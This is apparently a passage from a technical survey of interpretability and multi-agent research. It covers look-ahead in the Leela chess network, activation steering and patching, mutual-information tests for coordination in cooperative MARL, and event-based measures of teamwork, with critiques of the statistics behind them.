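*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's own third and fourth turns. Probes predicted where the seventh move would land better from the trained network than from an untrained one, but their accuracy was low. The head in layer 12 also carried information back from the fifth move in some kinds of puzzle.

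Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves landed on the same square and found that the mechanism depended heavily on the type, a difference that an average over all puzzles would hide. The head that Jenner and colleagues had identified mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, especially if checkmate followed. When the first three moves all landed on different squares, patching any single head had little effect.

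To test whether Leela represents more than one line of play, Cruz selected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which Leela chose about half the time. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line. We would expect this if the network compares the two lines, a possibility Jenner and colleagues had not tested.

The network might instead have learned many patterns that each include the squares of a typical combination. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. It could help to change the rules slightly so that a familiar combination no longer works, and see whether the activations for the later moves change appropriately.

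### Look-ahead that does not decide the move

Jenner and colleagues left out the puzzles that Leela got wrong because they saw no reason to expect the correct line to appear in the network. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied some of those puzzles in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* and found that the correct line often does appear there.

The researchers used the logit lens, which shows what move the network would choose if it stopped after a given layer. They switched off the contributions of all later layers and passed the result to the network's output stage. Moves chosen this way generally got stronger with depth, from a rating of 609 after the first layer to 2,268 for the full network. In some puzzles, however, an intermediate layer chose the winning move but the full network chose a different one. The researchers call these forgotten puzzles and found 8,648 of them using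 criteria similar to those of Jenner and colleagues.

When they repeated the look-ahead tests on these puzzles, they found the same pattern, with somewhat smaller effects. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In one puzzle, removing the single attention weight between the third and first moves reduced the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%. Look-ahead therefore still raised the probability of the right move, but not enough for Leela to choose it.

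The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that late layers favour safe moves. To test this, they calculated a direction in the activations that affects how much the chosen moves reduce the opponent's threats, and used it to make the network put less weight on reducing them. Steering in the second-to-last layer recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved.

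Random directions helped much less, so disturbance alone doesn't explain the result. But with the same edit, the network also solved 34.4% of the separate set of puzzles that no layer had solved, where a late layer had no visible solution to override. Steering may partly work by making the network more willing to sacrifice pieces, which is often correct in puzzles. There is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures, but the researchers don't know how the network implements it.

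They also checked whether Leela's training targets favoured the wrong moves. Leela's network is trained to match the moves favoured by tree search, so they ran that search on the forgotten puzzles. It favoured the correct move in 99.4% of them. The network's preference for safe moves probably works well in most games and carries over to rare positions where it is wrong.

Look-ahead can therefore influence a network's output but be outweighed by other parts of the network. Finding look-ahead isn't enough to predict the network's move, and a bad move doesn't prove that it was missing. To explain a particular choice, researchers need to measure what favoured each competing move.

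### Control is weaker evidence than explanation

A researcher can learn to control an agent without learning how it normally makes decisions. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, show this with a small grid that has an upper and a lower route to the goal. They recorded some journeys, rewarded those that took the desired route, and calculated a steering vector:

v = average of (G − b) × ∇ₕ log π(a | o)

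π(a | o) is the probability of action a after observation o, and ∇ₕ is the direction of change in the activations that would raise the logarithm of that probability fastest. G is the return under the new reward, and b is a baseline that reduces random variation. The calculation is similar to policy-gradient training, except that it does not change the network's weights and produces one vector to add to the activations while the agent plays. A vector for the upper route raised the probability of taking that route from 0.43 to 0.82, and a vector for the lower route raised the probability of taking the lower route from 0.57 to 0.83.

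A common alternative, subtracting the average activations in one kind of example from those in another, failed to steer the agent. Both kinds of journey start from the same observation, and this network has no memory, so its activations at the fork are identical and subtracting them gives zero. The activations differ only after the agent has turned, so the vector reflects the consequences of the choice. If a particular vector fails to steer an agent, that therefore doesn't show that the agent lacks the behaviour or that the behaviour can't be controlled.

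Poupart and colleagues found that their method also worked on chess networks that imitate human players. They calculated vectors from 40 puzzles for each of three tactics, and these vectors raised the typical probability of the correct move in new puzzles by a factor of about 1.5. In football, they changed specific behaviours of a team, and the effects carried over to other opponents.

These vectors are useful for control, but their success is weak evidence about the original policy. The method searches for any change that makes the desired action more likely, so it could succeed in a network that only reacts. Bush and colleagues' edits are stronger evidence because they took their vectors from probes trained to predict future moves and did not adjust them to make the agent take the long route. The edits could easily have failed if the explanation was wrong.

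### Edits that create unfamiliar states

Any edit to the activations may put the network into a state that never occurs in play. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that strong edits made their Sokoban agent act at random. Even when an edit worked, the agent often returned to a better plan once the editing stopped. They suggest that some edits failed because they changed the activations for one square while those for other squares still encoded the old route.

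Patching has a similar problem. Even if the clean and corrupted chessboards are both plausible, combining one square's activations from the corrupted board with the other 63 squares' activations from the clean one puts the network in a state that neither board would produce. Comparing the effects of patching different squares helps only partly, because patching changes the network less when a square's activations barely differ between the boards. The experiment with the single attention weight controls better for general damage, since removing thousands of other weights did less harm than removing that one.

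As with altered games, an edit that produces a specific predicted outcome is better evidence than one that makes the agent fail, because general damage is unlikely to make an agent solve a puzzle by a particular longer route.

Researchers could make the Sokoban test depend less on an artificial vector by using activations from the agent's own planning. They could build a second version of each level with a wall across the short route and record the network's activations as the agent plans the long route. They could then copy the activations that represent the route into the network as it plays the original level, and see whether the agent takes the long route even though the short one is open. The copied activations might also contain information about the wall, so the researchers would need to check that the agent wasn't just responding to a wall that isn't in the original level.

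## Correlated play and coordination: definitions and statistical tests

An agent on a team may succeed because of how its choices fit with its teammates' choices, and analyzing one network at a time can miss this. Recordings often show teammates moving together, but some of the possible reasons for this don't involve coordination.

### Coordination and common causes

Coordination is a dependence between teammates' choices that raises the team's return. In a fixed convention, agents learn complementary roles during joint training and follow them without reacting to each other. For example, if two agents must leave a room by different doors, one might always take the left door and the other the right. In responsive coordination, an agent changes its actions when its partner's behaviour changes, so it would take whichever door its partner wasn't heading for.

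Both kinds of pair do equally well until a partner is replaced. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey et al., 2026) notes that agents trained together typically develop conventions that are efficient but arbitrary, and that break down with unfamiliar partners. For example, two agents that learned in separate training runs to always go left will get in each other's way every time.

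Teammates' actions can also correlate because of a common cause, which influences both agents without either affecting the other. The cause can be a shared target, as when two predators chasing the same prey both turn when it turns. It can also be a shared clock, since agents that have each memorised a sequence of moves will act in step when their episodes start together. On many maps of the original StarCraft challenge, policies can win without using their observations.

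Similar training can also make agents act alike. Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, divided 12 networks into three groups of four. They trained each network separately to copy its group's teacher, a fixed network that turned eight numbers into one of four actions. The 12 networks exchanged no messages and got no reward for matching each other. When all 12 received the same input, members of a group still chose the same action 98.4% of the time. Two standard clustering programs, working only from the actions, recovered the three groups perfectly, even though the networks in each group were not coordinating.

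Agents can be coordinating even when their actions have a common cause. Two agents may attack together at step 50 because joint training taught them that attacking together works, which would be a fixed convention. Or each may have learned separately that step 50 is a good time to attack. Recordings of the two cases could look the same.

### Measuring dependence with mutual information

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For two quantities X and Y, it is

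I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

where p(x, y) is the probability that X = x and Y = y occur together. If X and Y are independent, p(x, y) equals p(x) p(y), every logarithm is zero, and the mutual information is zero. If X and Y are two fair coins that always land the same way, it is 1 bit.

Suppose a prey animal runs left or right with equal probability, and two predators each follow it with probability 0.9. Neither predator pays any attention to the other. The probabilities of their moves are:

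| | Second predator goes left | Second predator goes right |
|---|---|---|
| First predator goes left | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| First predator goes right | 0.09 | 0.41 |

The upper-left figure is ½ × 0.9 × 0.9 for the rounds in which the prey goes left, plus ½ × 0.1 × 0.1 for the rounds in which it goes right. The predators agree 82% of the time, although they would agree only half the time if their moves were independent. Their mutual information is

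2 × 0.41 × log₂(0.41 / 0.25) + 2 × 0.09 × log₂(0.09 / 0.25) = 0.585 − 0.265 = 0.32 bits

Conditional mutual information measures the dependence that remains once a third quantity, Z, is known:

I(X; Y | Z) = Σ p(z) Σ p(x, y | z) log₂ [ p(x, y | z) / (p(x | z) p(y | z)) ]

When the prey goes left, both predators go left with probability 0.81, which is 0.9 × 0.9. The other three combinations also match the products of the predators' separate probabilities, and the same holds when the prey goes right. The conditional mutual information is therefore zero, so the prey's direction accounts for all 0.32 bits.

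An analyst can do this calculation only if the recording includes the prey. The analyst can't tell from the predators' moves alone whether they were following the same prey or watching each other. A more direct test would be to replace one predator and check whether the other changes its behaviour.

Mutual information can also miss coordination. The agents with the fixed door convention never vary their choices, so knowing one agent's door removes no uncertainty about the other's, and their mutual information is zero. Their coordination would be visible only across many training runs, since each agent might take the left door in some runs and the right door in others.

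### Shared inputs inside the network

The same problem arises when researchers measure mutual information between networks' activations. Berg and colleagues measured it in their separately trained networks. When all the networks received the same inputs, activations were clearly more dependent within groups than between them. The ratio of within-group to between-group dependence fell to 1.01 when each network received its own random inputs, so the shared inputs had created the apparent groups.

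This control also raises a question about Berg and colleagues' main experiment, in which 12 agents earned rewards for choosing the same action as the rest of their group. Mutual information between the agents' activations revealed the groups, and the researchers treat this as evidence that the agents were coupled. But each agent was a network without memory, and its only inputs were its own identity and two targets that it shared with other members of its group. The agents could not have been responding to each other, because they received no information about what their partners were doing. Within an episode, the dependence between activations can only have come from the shared targets. Rewards for matching probably taught the agents to use those targets as a signal, which would make their coordination a fixed convention.

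### Five measures of team behaviour

Tessera and colleagues applied mutual information to trained teams in 37 scenarios. They describe team games as decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes (Dec-POMDPs), in which all agents earn the same reward, but each sees only part of the situation and chooses its actions from its own observations. In principle, an agent may need to remember what it has seen and work out what its teammates know. The researchers wanted to find out whether agents that do well in popular games do this.

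In Overcooked, one of the games, players share a small kitchen where they fetch ingredients, cook soup and deliver it. In the StarCraft challenge, each agent controls one unit in a battle and sees only what is near that unit. The study also included simple games with moving particles; Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own; and MaBrax, in which several agents control different joints of one simulated body.

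The researchers trained agents with two versions of PPO, called IPPO and MAPPO. In IPPO, each agent has its own value function, while MAPPO uses a value function with access to information from the whole team during training. They trained recurrent networks and networks without memory, with 10 seeds for each combination. They then calculated five measures from recorded play, each of which shows how much one kind of information improves the prediction of an agent's action:

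| Measure | Information that may improve the prediction | Information already taken into account |
|---|---|---|
| Observation–action relevance | The agent's current observation | None |
| History–action relevance | The agent's history | Its current observation |
| Private information flow | A teammate's history and current observation | The agent's own history and current observation |
| Action–action coupling | A teammate's action at the same step | Both agents' current observations |
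| Directed action information | A teammate's past observations and actions | The agent's own past observations and actions |

For example, the directed action information from agent i to agent j is

(1/T) Σ I(τᵢ; Aⱼ | τⱼ)

where Aⱼ is agent j's action at step t, τᵢ and τⱼ are the two agents' observations and actions before that step, and the sum runs over the T steps of an episode. The researchers divide each measure by the uncertainty about the action that remained beforehand, which puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. A value of 0.1 means that the extra information removes a tenth of that uncertainty.

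Estimates of mutual information from limited data tend to be too high. For example, the mutual information between two fair coins, calculated from the observed frequencies in 100 tosses of each, averages about 0.007 bits, although the true value is zero. Researchers therefore compare their estimates with a null baseline, which is the same measure calculated on data without the relationship of interest. Tessera and colleagues made their baseline by shuffling each agent's actions separately within each episode, which preserves the frequency of each action but breaks its connection to everything else. They counted a property as present if the real value exceeded the mean of the shuffled values.

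To test the value of memory, they used a different method. They paired recurrent and memoryless agents trained with the same algorithm and seed, then compared their returns with a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether the positive ones outweigh the negative ones by more than chance would explain. The researchers also required the recurrent agent's history–action relevance to exceed its null baseline.

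### Results in 37 scenarios

The table shows how many scenarios met each criterion:

| Games | Scenarios | Memory helped | Private information flow | Same-moment coupling | Directed influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle games | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| StarCraft, original maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| StarCraft, newer maps | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
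| Overcooked, original | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Overcooked, second version | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| All | 37 | 16 (43%) | 26 (70%) | 24 (65%) | 30 (81%) |

The result for memory is the most reliable because it compares returns. Recurrent networks did better than memoryless ones in 16 scenarios with these algorithms, although one or two of the 37 tests could have passed by chance. This does not show that memory is useless in the other 21. Hanabi players need to remember hints, but IPPO and MAPPO failed to make good use of recurrent networks there. In one layout of the original Overcooked, the typical recurrent agent scored 220 points less than the typical memoryless one. Players in that version see the whole kitchen, so memory offers little benefit, and a recurrent network may be harder to train.

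History–action relevance exceeded its null baseline in all 37 scenarios. Tessera and colleagues conclude that agents often keep track of past information that doesn't help them score. They also conclude that same-moment coupling and directed influence are distinct kinds of coordination, because 10 scenarios showed directed influence without same-moment coupling.

The particle games give the clearest support for the directed measure. In Speaker–Listener, the speaker knows which landmark is the goal but can't move, and the listener can move but learns about the goal only through the speaker's messages. A competent listener must therefore be using those messages, so the speaker is known to influence it. Directed action information was above 0.15 in this game, higher than in the other two particle games.

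The researchers also added noise to the observations of memoryless agents in two particle games. Returns fell further in Simple Spread, where observations predicted actions better, than in Simple Reference. This fits the idea that observation–action relevance indicates how much an agent relies on its observations, but two games are too few to establish it.

### How easily a result can pass by chance

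In a standard permutation test, the real value has to exceed nearly all of the shuffled values, often 95% of them. Tessera and colleagues require it to exceed only the mean of the shuffled values. If the agents' actions were unrelated and the shuffled data behaved like the real data, the real value would exceed that mean about half the time.

The PyPI page for the researchers' software, *dec pomdp diagnostics*, includes a demonstration with two agents whose observations and actions are random and independent. Private information flow is 0.0377, compared with 0.0355 for the shuffled data, and directed action information is 0.0365, compared with 0.0360. Both would pass the rule in the paper. The software rejects them because it requires a margin of 0.01, which the paper does not mention. By default, it uses only five shuffles per run, so even a rule that required the real value to exceed all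 five would let unrelated data pass one time in six.

The researchers also take the highest value among the agents in each run, then check whether any training set-up shows the property. They call this conservative because they declare a property absent only if no agent shows it under any set-up. But it makes false positives more likely. If two agents in four set-ups produced eight independent measurements, each with an even chance of exceeding the mean of the shuffled data, the probability that at least one would exceed it is 1 − (½)⁸, or 99.6%.

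Taking the highest shuffled value in the same way would largely correct this and bring the chance of a false pass back to about half. Tessera and colleagues don't say whether they did this, and they don't report the shuffled values. The false-pass rate was probably below 99.6%, because 13 of the 37 scenarios failed the test for same-moment coupling. If each scenario had an even chance of passing, 24 or more would pass about one time in 20, and 30 or more about one time in 10,000. This calculation treats the scenarios as independent, which isn't quite true. Chance is therefore a plausible explanation for much of the 65% figure for same-moment coupling (24 scenarios), but not for the 81% figure for directed influence (30 scenarios).

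The same-moment effects were also small. In both versions of Overcooked, knowing a teammate's action removed at most about 2% of the remaining uncertainty about an agent's action.

### What shuffling removes

Shuffling each agent's actions removes the influence of common causes along with any influence between the agents. In the predator example, the real moves share 0.32 bits and the shuffled moves share almost none, so the predators would pass easily even though they ignore each other. Tessera and colleagues' measures reduce this problem by accounting for observations or histories, but they can't remove the effect of a common cause that these don't capture. PyPI acknowledges that same-moment coupling may come from "shared unobserved drivers". Two recurrent agents that count steps and change direction at step 50 would show such coupling if their current observations didn't include the time.

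An analyst could preserve the effect of the common cause, the prey's direction, by shuffling the second predator's moves separately for rounds in which the prey went left and rounds in which it went right. The shuffled predators would still agree 82% of the time and share 0.32 bits, so the real data would no longer differ noticeably from the shuffled data. To do this, the analyst has to know about the common cause, which in a real game might be one of hundreds of features.

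A further problem is that the estimates can be too high for memoryless agents. Such an agent chooses its action from its current observation, with some randomness. Once that observation is known, earlier ones can't help predict the action, so the agent's true history–action relevance is zero. But in two layouts of the original Overcooked, the estimates for memoryless agents were 0.17 and 0.16, about twice the 0.09 and 0.08 for recurrent agents.

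The likely cause is that the program estimates by grouping moments with similar observations, because a game has too many possible observations for it to find many identical ones. Within a group, earlier observations can help identify exactly what the agent saw, and therefore what it did. The null baseline doesn't correct this error, because shuffling the actions also breaks their connection to the current observation. The finding that agents use their history in all 37 scenarios is therefore weak evidence of memory.

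This problem affects private information flow even more. An agent in a decentralised game acts only on its own history and observation. Once these are known exactly, nothing a teammate knows can improve the prediction of its action, unless the agents share a source of randomness. Without one, the true value is zero, and positive estimates must come from error or from incomplete information about the agent's own situation. Tessera and colleagues regard the rise from 20% of layouts in the original Overcooked to 82% in the second version, which hides some information from each player, as validation of the measure. The rise shows that the estimates respond to the new design, but not that they measure the use of a teammate's private information. By the same reasoning, the true value of same-moment coupling is also zero for memoryless agents.

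### Prediction and causal influence

Directed action information avoids this problem because it leaves out the agent's current observation, through which a teammate's earlier actions can influence the agent. For example, if a listener receives a message and then turns left, the speaker's past actions help predict the turn.

One agent's past can predict another's action without influencing it. Suppose the first predator can see the prey turn one step before the second can. The first predator's observations will then predict the second predator's next move, even if the second can't see the first. The order of events rules out an influence from the later action on the earlier one, but a common cause may still have reached one agent sooner.

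The paper is inconsistent about whether directed action information measures causation. Its decision rule describes a value above the baseline as "indicating genuine causal influence from past actions", but Tessera and colleagues later write that their measures capture statistical dependence rather than causal relationships, and their software page says the same. The later description is correct. The 81% figure means that, in 30 scenarios, at least one agent's past helped predict a teammate's action more than it did in the shuffled data.

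### Synergy and redundancy

Mutual information between two agents' actions does not show how the agents combine to produce a result. Information decomposition divides what several sources reveal about a target into different kinds of information. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, give this formula for two sources:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

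Redundant information is available from either source alone. If two agents always make the same move, each agent's move gives the same information about the team's score. Synergistic information is available only from both sources together. If two agents each toss a fair coin and the team scores when the coins match, seeing one coin does not help predict the score, but seeing both is enough to know it.

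The formula has four unknown parts, but the data determine only three independent quantities: the information about Y from X₁, from X₂, and from both together. Researchers must therefore choose a definition for one of the parts. A common choice defines the redundant information as the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y).

Synergy can occur without interaction. In the earlier example, the predators do not interact, but each one's move provides 0.53 bits about the prey's direction, and the two moves together provide 0.74 bits. With this definition of redundancy, 0.53 bits are redundant and the remaining 0.21 are synergistic. Two moves are more informative than one because when the predators agree, the prey has almost certainly gone the same way.

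### Groups of language models

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) uses information decomposition to study groups of agents based on large language models such as GPT-4.1. In the main experiments, 10 agents each proposed a whole number, and the group succeeded when the numbers added up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and did not know the group's size. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all respond in the same way, the total can swing back and forth past the target, so it helps if they adjust their guesses differently.

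Riedl randomly assigned groups to one of three conditions. Some agents received only the rules, some also received a persona with details such as an occupation and personality, and some received a persona and an instruction to think about what other agents might do. One of his tests compares how well the group's present error V predicts its next error with how well the agents' individual guesses Xₖ predict it:

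S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

A positive result indicates synergy, because the total carries information that the separate guesses don't. A negative result is harder to interpret. If 10 agents made identical guesses that each carried 0.3 bits, the formula would subtract 3 bits and could hide any synergy. Riedl therefore also measured synergy between pairs of agents, and how much groups of three revealed about the next error.

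Riedl shuffled the data in two ways to identify where any structure came from. One shuffle broke the link between guesses and the agents that made them, to test for stable individual roles. The other shifted agents' sequences of guesses in time, which preserved each agent's own pattern but disrupted its alignment with the others. Using both is more informative than a single complete shuffle, because each removes a different kind of structure. Riedl also corrected for the upward bias in small samples and compared the results with a baseline model that had no synergy between agents.

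Both main tests found synergy. According to Riedl and Rosas, groups given only the rules showed synergy over time but little alignment between agents. Personas produced stable differences, with some agents consistently guessing lower than others. Groups that were also told to think about others were the only ones in which the guesses of three agents carried clearly more information about the next group error than expected by chance.

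Random assignment makes this good evidence that the instruction changed the groups' behaviour, but the result does not show that the agents were predicting each other's guesses. They never saw those guesses, so each agent could respond only to the feedback on the group's total, which every agent received. The instruction may have made each agent adjust its guesses more steadily, which would also make the group's next error easier to predict.

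Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted which groups would succeed, but their interaction did (p = 0.014). Riedl takes this to mean that a group needs both a common goal and complementary roles. This is plausible, but he varied the prompts, not synergy and redundancy directly, so something else about the successful groups, such as how cautiously their members adjusted their guesses, could have raised both measures and the chance of success.

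## Measuring how teammates divide work and depend on each other

Common causes can easily distort statistical measures of dependence, and a result such as 0.02 bits tells readers little about what a team did. Researchers can instead count events in the game, such as two agents choosing the same job or one agent using an object that another put down. Anyone can check these counts against the recordings.

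### Choosing what to count

In *Coordination Matters* (2026), Cardei, Landers and Doryab choose their measures in three steps. They find the moments when agents' choices depend on each other, define events that a program can detect at those moments, and interpret the counts together with the team's return. Where possible, they divide each count by the number of such moments. A team with 10 conflicts in 20 such moments has a rate of 0.5, while a team with 12 conflicts in 60 has a rate of 0.2. *Collab-Overcooked* (2025), a benchmark for language-model agents, similarly divides the number of requests to a partner that advance the task by the number of collaborations the task requires.

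Cardei and colleagues look at four dimensions of teamwork, with different measures for each of three games:

| Dimension | Task allocation | Foraging | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference | Tasks chosen by several agents at once | Failed attempts to load food | Blocked moves |
| Joint completion | Tasks finished per step | Food collected | Deliveries |
| Division of labour | Different tasks taken on at once | How evenly agents take part, and with how many partners | How evenly agents deliver |
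| Efficiency | Agents forced to idle | Delay before loading | Steps per delivery, time spent doing nothing |

Hardly any measure carries over from one game to another, so researchers have to use their judgment to choose measures for each game. With enough measures to choose from, they will probably find one on which two teams differ by chance. Choosing the measures before comparing the teams is safer.

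### Counting conflicts in a task-allocation game

The first game, STAT (Spatial Task Allocation Testbed), has tasks scattered over a grid. An agent without a task chooses one, travels to it and works on it for a fixed time. It can't switch tasks on the way. If several agents choose the same task at once, the nearest gets it and the others lose that time step. Every agent sees the whole game, and agents can't block each other, so they coordinate almost entirely by choosing different tasks.

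Suppose five agents start together. Three choose task A, one chooses B and one chooses C. The number of conflicts, K, is the number of tasks that more than one agent chose, so K = 1. Two of the agents that chose A idle. At the next step, those two both choose D, so K is 1 again and one of them idles. At the third step, that agent chooses E and gets it. The team has had 2 conflicts in 3 moments of choice, or 0.67 per moment. Its agents have idled for a total of 3 steps, or 1 per moment.

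If the agents had chosen A, A, B, B and C at the first step, K would have been 2, but still only two agents would have idled. Forced idling is therefore a better measure than K of the time lost to conflicts.

Cardei and colleagues trained teams with up to nine algorithms on each of nine versions of the game, using five seeds for each combination. They compared every pair of algorithms within each version. In 121 of the 276 comparisons, the average returns were within 1% of each other. Of those 121, 31 differed at least twofold in conflicts and 38 in forced idling.

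One such pair comes from a version with five agents and 50 tasks. MAA2C is a policy-gradient method with the same kind of team-wide value function as MAPPO. In IQL, each agent learns separately by Q-learning.

| | MAA2C | IQL |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 2,672 | 2,675 |
| Tasks finished per step | 0.189 | 0.189 |
| Conflicts per moment of choice | 0.032 | 0.124 |
| Agents forced to idle per moment of choice | 0.033 | 0.218 |

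The difference in conflicts is much larger than the uncertainty in either figure, but it has little effect on the return because conflicts waste little time in this game. At least one agent gets a task at every moment of choice, so an episode with 50 tasks has at most 50 such moments. The IQL team therefore loses at most 50 × 0.218, or about 11, steps of agents' time to conflicts, out of about 1,320 if it finishes every task.

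Some of the 31 differences in conflicts are less reliable. In the smallest version, teams trained with DQN had more than twice as many conflicts per moment as IPPO teams (0.093 versus 0.040), but the difference was not statistically significant in the researchers' own test. The published results for MAPPO and IPPO are also identical in seven of the nine versions, so many of the 276 comparisons are duplicates.

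Return can also be misleading when the team grows. With 12 tasks, going from three MAPPO agents to five raised conflicts from 0.14 to 0.22 per moment. The larger team finished about a quarter sooner, but its return was slightly lower, at 507 compared with 513. The reward function subtracts a point for each agent on nearly every step, so adding agents can lower the return even when the team finishes sooner.

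The ordinary reward doesn't directly penalise conflicts, which might explain why some teams have so many. To test this, Cardei and colleagues retrained three kinds of team with a one-point penalty for each agent that lost a contested task. Conflicts fell by 22.4% with FDQN, where a central network chooses for the whole team, by 11.7% with QMIX, which combines the agents' separate value estimates, and by 3.8% with IQL. The return, calculated without the penalty, changed by less than 0.4% in each case.

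This is stronger evidence than the comparison between algorithms because only the reward differed. It shows that training can reduce conflicts with almost no effect on the return. The drop for IQL may be due to chance, since the earlier estimate of its conflicts in this version was uncertain by about 4% either way. IQL teams still had about three times as many conflicts as FDQN teams, so the missing penalty explains only part of the difference between algorithms.

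### Failed loads and blocked moves

To collect a piece of food in the foraging game, agents must stand beside it and load it at the same time, and their combined levels must be high enough for that food. In teams of two agents that could see everything, the MAPPO team had a return of 0.984 and the IQL team had a return of 0.994. But 53% of the MAPPO team's attempts to load food failed, compared with 19% of the IQL team's. The IQL team also collected food 16% faster. The return doesn't show this difference in speed because, in this setting, it matches the fraction of food collected.

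A failed load may be harmless. Cardei and colleagues separately count synchronisation failures, in which the agents beside the food could have collected it but didn't all load. These made up only 3.4% of the MAPPO team's attempts, so in most of its failures the agents beside the food weren't strong enough to collect it. One agent may have kept trying to load while it waited for its partner.

A low failure rate can also mean that a team hardly does anything. With three agents that could see everything, QMIX had the lowest rate of failed loads of the four algorithms, at 21%, but collected only 0.16 pieces of food per episode on average. The MAPPO and IPPO teams failed in more than half of their loads but collected almost three pieces per episode.

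The same problem occurs in the warehouse game, where agents carry shelves through shared aisles. In one layout with four agents, the MAPPO team made 0.12 deliveries per episode and the IPPO team made 2.7, even though 0.16% of the MAPPO team's forward moves were blocked, compared with 2.3% of the IPPO team's. A low rate of blocked moves therefore doesn't show by itself that a team manages traffic well.

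The steps-per-delivery figures are even more misleading, at 42 for MAPPO and 132 for IPPO. The software records zero for any episode without a delivery, which lowers the average of a team that seldom delivers. Dividing the 500 steps of an episode by the average number of deliveries gives about 4,200 for MAPPO and 185 for IPPO. Cardei and colleagues warn about this problem and recommend reading the measure alongside the number of deliveries.

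### When one agent's action enables another's

Avoiding conflicts is only part of teamwork. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, count how often one agent's action makes another's possible. They describe each action by its preconditions, which are facts that must be true beforehand, and its effects, which are facts it makes true. Agents j and i are interdependent if

effects of j's action ⊆ preconditions of i's later action

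The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. In Overcooked, for example, one player puts an onion on the counter, which makes "onion on counter" true, and the other picks it up, which requires "onion on counter" to be true. The first player is the giver and the second is the receiver. The interdependence is constructive if the onion ends up in a delivered soup and the players haven't just passed it back and forth.

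The researchers studied four kinds of agent, called COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP. Each had trained with a varied population of partners so that it could play with unfamiliar ones. The researchers used one kitchen where a player can make soup alone and another where the players must work together. These are the average results with human partners:

| Agent | Reward, help optional | Constructive interdependencies | Reward, help required | Constructive interdependencies |
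|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.89 | 56.9 | 11.37 |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.92 | 44.1 | 8.69 |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.38 | 60.6 | 12.05 |
| FCP | 22.6 | 0.97 | 35.3 | 7.06 |

Reward and constructive interdependence were only weakly correlated where help was optional (0.19), compared with 0.81 where it was required. The design of the kitchen that required help partly explains the higher correlation. All four teams there earned between 5.0 and 5.1 points per constructive interdependence, as expected if every soup needs the same number of handovers. Counting constructive interdependencies in that kitchen therefore adds little information beyond the reward.

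Without human partners, the clearest gap appeared when each agent played with a copy of itself in the kitchen where help was optional. Pairs of COLE agents and pairs of HSP agents both earned 120, but the COLE pairs averaged 10.2 constructive interdependencies, while the HSP pairs averaged 1.8. The HSP pairs weren't necessarily worse teams, because players can also coordinate by dividing up the kitchen and staying out of each other's way.

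Biswas and colleagues also paired the agents with a scripted player that put onions on the counter for its partner. COLE averaged 0.60 constructive interdependencies, compared with 4.43 when both players followed the script's plan. The four agents left between 76% and 100% of the opportunities unused. HSP and FCP also earned no reward, so for these two the reward alone showed a problem.

The researchers describe the unused opportunities as rejected attempts to cooperate, but their definition doesn't depend on what either player intends or notices. A player may put an onion down to free its hands, and its partner may pick it up much later without having seen who left it. The two would still count as a giver and a receiver. If nobody picked up the onion, putting it down would count as a rejected attempt.

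Agents that can't see their partner would provide a useful baseline, since they could still use what it leaves behind. Even if a team's count of such uses were above this baseline, researchers would have to change the giver's behaviour to find out whether the receiver responds.

People's opinions of the agents differed from the counts. In the kitchen where help was optional, the agents left 70% to 98% of people's opportunities unused. Yet people rated the statement "My partner responded to my attempts to work with them" 3.33 out of 5 on average, slightly above neutral. They may have misjudged their partners or noticed help that the count doesn't include, such as fetching a dish while the other player fills the pot.

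In a preliminary experiment, Biswas and colleagues added a reward for constructive interdependence during training. The count rose for all three kinds of agent they tested, while the reward for soup stayed about the same. As with the penalty for conflicts, training changed how the agents worked together but had little effect on the original reward.

Using this method in another game requires a new list of facts, preconditions and effects. The researchers wrote one for a rescue game in which a firefighter puts out a fire so that a nurse can treat a victim faster. Writing one for football would be harder, because a player can help just by drawing a defender away.

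### Assigning each agent its contribution

The simplest way to measure an agent's contribution is to count the necessary jobs it completes. *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (2025) does this for a person and an agent making burgers together:

agent's share = agent's key events / (agent's key events + person's key events)

An agent that completes 6 of 10 key events has a share of 60%. This share doesn't count moving out of its partner's way.

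The Shapley value, from game theory, credits an agent with the difference it makes to the team's return, averaged over the orders in which the team could form. Suppose agent A earns 2 alone, B earns 4 alone, and together they earn 10. A adds 2 if it comes first and 10 − 4 = 6 if it joins B, so its value is 4. B adds 4 or 8, so its value is 6. The two values add up to the team's 10. According to *Collective eXplainable AI* (2021), the Shapley value gives only an average contribution and can't explain a particular episode or action. Estimating it also takes many episodes, because every group of agents has to play.

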